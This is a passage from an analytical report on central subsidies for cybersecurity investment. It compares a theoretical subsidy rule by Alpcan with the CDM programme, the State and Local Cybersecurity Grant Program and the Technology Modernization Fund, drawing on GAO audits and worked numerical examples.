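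The larger gap is that all these experiments fixed the subsidy or reward rates before play began or let other players choose them. Nobody could get a better rate from a manager by contributing less, so the results provide little evidence on whether units would anticipate changes in their rates. An experiment could test this by giving six players the private benefits from Alpcan's example and adjusting λ after each round. The player in unit 1's position would settle at an investment of 0.94 as a price-taker, but at 0.55 if all six players anticipated rate changes, a difference large enough to detect. The other five would invest nearly the same amounts in either case, so only one player per group would be informative and the experiment would need many groups.

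## What has happened where a central body paid for units' security?

Three US government programmes put a central body in roughly the risk manager's position, with limited money for technology that separate agencies, states or cities then have to run themselves. Two pay only for security, and the third, the Technology Modernization Fund, pays for government computer projects of all kinds, including some for security.

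None of the three programmes withheld money from a comparable group of units, so nobody can measure directly how much of the investment would not have happened without the subsidy. Most of the evidence comes from GAO audits, which check whether the money went where the rules required and whether the projects delivered what their owners had forecast. None of the programmes follows Alpcan's rule.

| | Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation | State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program | Technology Modernization Fund |
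|---|---|---|---|
| Central share of the cost | All of the purchase, none of the later upkeep | 90 percent in 2022, falling to 60 percent in 2025 | All of it at first, but agencies repay half or more under recent terms |
| Does the payment grow with the unit's investment? | No, the centre chooses and buys the tools | Yes, up to a fixed allotment for each state | Only within a project that a board has approved |
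| Baseline | None | No figure, but grants may not replace state or local money | None for spending |
| Who measures the result | Dashboards fed by the tools themselves | The recipients, through progress reports and self-assessments | The agencies, with checks by GAO |
| Status | Running in mid-2025, with costs estimated to 2031 | Expired in September 2025, not renewed | Able to make awards until December 11, 2026 |

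### Free tools, then the upkeep

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) developed the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program in 2012 to show federal agencies what is on their networks and which weaknesses to fix first. In 2020, GAO put the program's cost at about $10.9 billion, and it later estimated around $10 billion through 2031.

Vijay D'Souza, a GAO director, told Federal News Network that DHS covered the upfront costs and that the agencies would gradually take over the maintenance, which is expensive. In the model's terms, the subsidy rate starts at 100 percent and later drops to zero. Because DHS decides what to buy, the purchase is less like a proportional subsidy than like the free security that Zhuang and Bier studied.

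A subsidy that covers only the purchase price can pay for the wrong part of the cost. Suppose a monitoring tool costs 2 to buy and 1 a year to run, and is worth 0.8 a year to the agency that has it and another 1 to agencies on connected networks. The government as a whole should want the tool, since the total benefit of 1.8 a year exceeds the running cost by 0.8, which recovers the purchase price in two and a half years. The agency will accept the tool if it is free, but will then have a reason to let it lapse, because it would be paying 1 a year for something worth 0.8 to it. A further subsidy of just over 0.2 a year would keep the tool running.

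GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020) examined the Federal Aviation Administration, the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration. All three had generally deployed the tools, but the hardware inventories the tools were supposed to produce had faults. The agencies listed limited resources among their difficulties. They also couldn't resolve problems directly with the contractors, a drawback of central purchasing that the model leaves out. DHS responded by tracking the risk that agencies would run short of resources, holding forums where they could raise concerns, and collecting their feedback on the contractors' work.

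This is good evidence that free tools get installed, at least in three agencies, but weaker evidence about what happens when the central money stops, because an agency that complains about its budget may still pay for the upkeep. D'Souza said that DHS was supposed to help the agencies make their case to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, and that this was "not easy". The agencies' money comes from the same government as the subsidy, so making them pay for upkeep partly means moving the expense from one budget request to another. A company's divisions are in a similar position if headquarters approves their budgets, but an independent country in an international organisation is not.

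The programme does let the centre see the results, which Alpcan's manager cannot do. Each agency's dashboard feeds a federal one, and MeriTalk's *GAO Flags CDM Program on Guidance, Data Quality Issues* describes how OMB and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that runs the programme, use it to see the whole government's position. But the figures come from the subsidised tools. If a tool misses a laptop, the dashboard does too, so an agency with a poor inventory can look safer than one with a complete inventory. Paying agencies according to the dashboard would give them a reason to leave such gaps alone.

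GAO reviewed the programme again in *Cybersecurity* (June 2025) and found that it had met two of its four goals. The programme lacked sufficient guidance on managing network security and protecting data, and CISA hadn't fully updated its guidance on tracking cloud assets. These findings concern the programme's overall performance, so they can't show what the agencies would have bought if DHS had given them nothing, or had paid part of the bill every year instead of all of it at the start.

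### A local share that rises every year

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program is the closest of the three to a proportional subsidy. Congress created it in November 2021 and authorised $1 billion over four years: $200 million for 2022, $400 million for 2023, $300 million for 2024 and $100 million for 2025. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), another audit with the same main title, published in April, describes the rules. A state applies for itself and its local governments, and must pass at least 80 percent of the money on to the local governments. FEMA, the emergency agency that handles the payments, requires 25 percent to go to rural areas, and this share counts towards the 80 percent.

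Recipients have to pay part of each project's cost. Their share was 10 percent in 2022 and 20 percent in 2023, and it reached 40 percent in 2025, according to FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2025 State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program Key Changes*. Each dollar they paid was matched by nine federal dollars in 2022 and by $1.50 in 2025. Before any waivers, the 2022 money required about $22 million in local funds, and the $91.75 million available for 2025 required about $61 million. The 2025 round therefore offered less than half as much federal money as the 2022 round but required almost three times as much local money.

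Within a round, the federal payment rises with the recipient's spending at a fixed rate, as p_i x_i does in Alpcan's rule, but the ceiling and how the money is divided are different.

Each state's payment is capped at its allotment, so a state that has used up its allotment gets nothing for doing more, as under a capped tax credit. The subsidy rate therefore affects whether to spend another dollar only in places that would otherwise spend less than the grant and its match. The 2021 act bars recipients from using the grants to replace state or local money. That rule implies a baseline, but the act sets no figure, so an auditor would have to work out what a county would have spent without the grant.

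The division of money takes little account of where it would do the most good. Each of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico gets at least 1 percent of the year's total, and four smaller territories get 0.25 percent each. These minimums alone account for 53 percent of the money. Alpcan's rule would instead set each unit's rate by its marginal contribution. Congress asked CISA to study a formula based on risk by September 30, 2024. CISA missed that deadline, and at the time of GAO's audit officials expected to finish in 2025.

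Units did get a larger subsidy for joint projects. In 2025, a group of eligible bodies had to pay 30 percent of a project's cost instead of 40, which cut the price to each of them by a quarter. Under the model with spillovers, work that protects others should also get a larger subsidy, but the size of the increase should depend on how much protection the work gives. None of the seven applicants whose files GAO examined had proposed a joint project of this kind in the first two years.

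Take-up was almost complete. Of the 56 eligible states and territories, 54 applied in 2022 and 55 in 2023, although the local share had doubled. The effect of the larger share is unclear because the money on offer doubled too. States could also apply for a waiver for economic hardship, and the four smaller territories didn't have to pay a share.

States also committed to very little by applying. In 2022 DHS focused on two requirements, a planning committee and a cybersecurity plan, and let applicants mark their projects "to be determined" while it held back the money. By August 1, 2024, it had provided $172 million to 33 states and territories, 29 percent of the amount authorised for the first two years. This funded 839 projects, at an average of about $205,000 each. Alpcan estimated that subsidy rates would take three to six months to settle in a company. Although the rates for the DHS grants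 were fixed in advance, most of the money had not yet reached a project two years after DHS announced the grants.

GAO found that DHS had met the law's requirements for reviewing applications, and that all seven applicants in its sample met the eligibility rules, with the exceptions DHS allowed. The checks were mostly of documents. CISA used a checklist to confirm that each plan covered 16 required topics. Each year, recipients report their own progress and complete an anonymous self-assessment of their security. A unit that must produce a plan will produce one, but the plan is weak evidence of effort that the centre can't see.

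The nine state and territory offices that GAO interviewed were broadly positive about the programme. StateScoop reported that some told GAO that inexperienced grants staff and turnover had made it hard to administer. The matching share grew each year, and SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026) describes the programme as generally well received apart from criticism of the matching rule. These are the views of recipients, who would welcome the money whether or not it changed what they did.

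### When the grants ended

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program expired in September 2025. Quinlan (2026) reports that the House of Representatives had advanced a bill to fund it through 2033, but it didn't get through the Senate (*Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities*). In June 2026 a coalition of state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million for one year, about the programme's yearly average. In September, Congress's stopgap spending bill extended many expiring programmes, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Section-by-Section* summary lists no extension for the grants. Technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing for renewal in November, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026). They argued that federal money helps smaller governments withstand faster attacks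 that use AI.

The rising local share seems meant to prepare recipients for the end of the subsidy, but the last step, from 40 to 100 percent, makes security work two and a half times as expensive for them. A unit with Alpcan's logarithmic benefit would cut its investment by 60 percent. A unit whose investment responds half as strongly to price, with an elasticity of one half, would cut it by 37 percent.

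The cuts would affect some projects more than others, because a firewall keeps working for some years after its grant ends, while monitoring contracts and training have to be paid for again. GAO's list of approved projects includes $22 million for upgrading equipment, but also $22 million for monitoring, $15 million for training and $8 million for outside contractors.

Nobody yet knows how far recipients have cut back, because each award lasts four years. The first awards began to run out only in late 2026, and money from the 2025 round can support projects until about 2029. The evidence so far covers only what officials intend. Officials from three of the states that GAO interviewed stressed the need to renew the programme, while others planned to continue their projects with state or local money or with other federal grants. If they use other federal grants, the federal government will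 still be paying, through a different office.

Other support has also shrunk, which will make the effect of the grants hard to isolate. Quinlan reports that the federal government has withdrawn part of its funding from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which provided free monitoring and other help to 18,000 public bodies and operators of essential services. A city that cuts its security spending in 2027 may be responding to the loss of the grants or of the center's help. StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (2026) reports that state technology chiefs' main concerns include unreliable funding and smaller jurisdictions' thin resources. Those concerns fit a shortage of cash better than the unwillingness in Alpcan's model.

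### Money that agencies pay back

The Technology Modernization Fund deals with a shortage of cash more directly. Congress created it in December 2017 to help federal agencies replace ageing computer systems. Agencies propose projects, and a board chaired by the federal chief information officer chooses among them. Each chosen agency then signs a repayment agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the fund. Under the original terms, the agency repaid the whole award plus a fee, starting within a year of receiving the money and finishing within five.

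GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) describes how these terms changed. GSA dropped the fees after Congress added $1 billion to the fund in March 2021. In July 2022 GAO decided that the law allowed repayment of less than the full amount. In February 2024 GSA set a minimum repayment of 50 percent for new awards, unless both GSA and OMB approved an exception. In May 2025 GSA moved back towards full repayment. Its *TMF Strengthens Longevity Through Enhanced Repayment Model* presents this as a way to keep money available for further projects. Partial repayment remains possible for urgent cybersecurity and modernisation work.

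An award that an agency repays in full still contains a small subsidy, because the agency pays later and without interest. If it repays in five equal yearly instalments and having money a year sooner is worth 4 percent, full repayment costs it about 89 cents for each dollar it received, a subsidy of 11 percent. At 50 percent repayment, the subsidy is about 55 percent. In Alpcan's model, a unit with a logarithmic benefit would raise its investment by 12 percent under full repayment and more than double it under 50 percent repayment. An agency that wants a project but can't fund it from a single year's budget might respond strongly to either.

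The repayment rate also determines how many projects the fund can support. If half of every award is repaid, each dollar from Congress eventually supports two dollars of projects. If all of it is repaid, the fund can go on indefinitely, but it gives agencies little financial reason to do anything they wouldn't have done with an ordinary loan. Alpcan's manager doesn't face this choice, because the budget covers one period and the subsidies aren't repaid.

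By June 2025 the fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 unclassified projects at 40 agencies and offices. Of these, 24 were expected to save a total of $1.06 billion, but only 11 had saved anything, for a total of $13.5 million. That is less than the $21.2 million spent running the fund's office from late 2018 to the end of 2024. GAO considers the slow start unsurprising, since 98 percent of the expected savings belong to projects that won't realize all their savings until 2027 or later. GSA objected that the savings figure leaves out costs that agencies avoided, and GAO agreed that including them would raise it.

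There is some reason to doubt the savings forecasts. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2023) reported that eight projects had already saved $14.8 million, slightly more than the total reported two years later. In June 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs cut the forecast for one identity project from $210 million to $35 million, which lowers the $1.06 billion total by about a sixth. Six completed projects were far enough along for GAO to compare savings with forecasts, and two had met their targets or were on track. The six received $38.5 million and were forecast to save $62.2 million. If the one project that is still saving money reaches its target, they will have saved about $11.4 million in total.

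Officials blamed the shortfalls on functions dropped from projects and on unexpectedly high costs of moving systems. Both explanations are believable, but the fund's rules also give agencies a reason to overestimate savings. A proposal has to include an estimate of savings, and repayment doesn't depend on achieving them, so an agency that forecasts too much loses little. Alpcan's scheme tries to avoid this kind of misreporting. Six projects are too few to show whether the shortfalls came from optimism or bad luck.

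Savings are also a poor measure for security. In 37 of the 68 projects, the agencies expected no savings and had other aims, such as reducing security risks. One of the two successes was a security project at the US Agency for International Development, which received $5.7 million and saved $137,000, just above its target of $135,299. GAO's method correctly counts that as a success, but it doesn't measure whether the agency's networks became harder to attack. An agency that repays the money for a security project has no savings to draw on and has to use its ordinary budget. Full repayment therefore discourages security projects more than projects that cut costs. The exception for urgent cybersecurity work reduces that problem.

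Repayments haven't made the fund independent of Congress. They were supposed to finance new projects, but Government Executive's *TMF’s planned cost savings have been ‘minimal’ in reality, GAO finds* (2023) described them as slow and slim. The fund also needs legal authority to spend its money. That authority lapsed on December 12, 2025, freezing nearly $200 million, according to FedScoop's *Congress tees up spending package to extend TMF authorization through September*. The fund could make no new awards until early 2026, when Congress renewed the authority until the end of September.

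The September 2026 stopgap extended it again, to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The fund was investing again by early October. *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) reports four new awards worth $83 million at the departments of State, Agriculture and Transportation, with aims such as faster permits and the use of AI.

The lapse is the closest these programmes came to a sudden loss of central money, but it is weak evidence of how agencies would respond to one, because it stopped new awards without taking money from agencies that already had it. It does show a practical limit on the advice to fix subsidy rates in advance, since a manager can't promise rates for longer than its own authority lasts. It is hard to tell how agencies responded to the changes in repayment terms because Congress's billion dollars arrived in the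 same period, so any increase in projects could reflect either better terms or more money. An agency that expected the terms to improve also had a reason to delay its proposal, as a unit in Alpcan's scheme has a reason to hold back if that will raise its rate.

Some states have their own funds, including competitive grants and revolving funds. In *The modernization gap*, Bafundo (2026) reviewed all 50 states and interviewed 20 officials about how states use these funds and what happens when the money ends. A review like this can describe how projects fare afterwards, but, like the federal audits, it has difficulty establishing what the agencies would have done without the fund.

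### Who pays inside companies

Alpcan's main example is a company, but the public evidence on companies is much thinner because they rarely publish how they divide security costs between headquarters and business units. The closest study, *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (Moore, Dynes and Chang, 2015), draws on interviews with 40 executives in finance, retail, healthcare and government about how organisations prioritise security spending. It describes an earlier period in which most firms followed industry best practice without understanding their own risks in detail, and many persistently underfunded security. This is consistent with the underinvestment in the model but suggests a different cause. A firm that can't say how a security risk affects its business may spend too little even if it has no other division to free ride on.

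Cambridge Judge Business School's *Beyond the firewall* (2026), also based on interviews, found organisations that share responsibility for cybersecurity across departments. This doesn't necessarily mean the departments share the cost, since a department can have a duty to protect its systems while headquarters buys all the tools.

How a company divides the bill matters more than how much of it headquarters pays. Suppose headquarters buys a monitoring service for 100 and recovers the cost from ten divisions. If it charges each division 10 regardless of use, no division saves money by using the service less. If it charges for each connected computer, a division can cut its bill by leaving computers out, so the charge acts as a tax on the investment headquarters wants. A survey that recorded only the share paid by headquarters would find zero in both cases. To compare company practice with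 Alpcan's rule, a researcher would need to ask what a division pays, or receives, for connecting one more computer.
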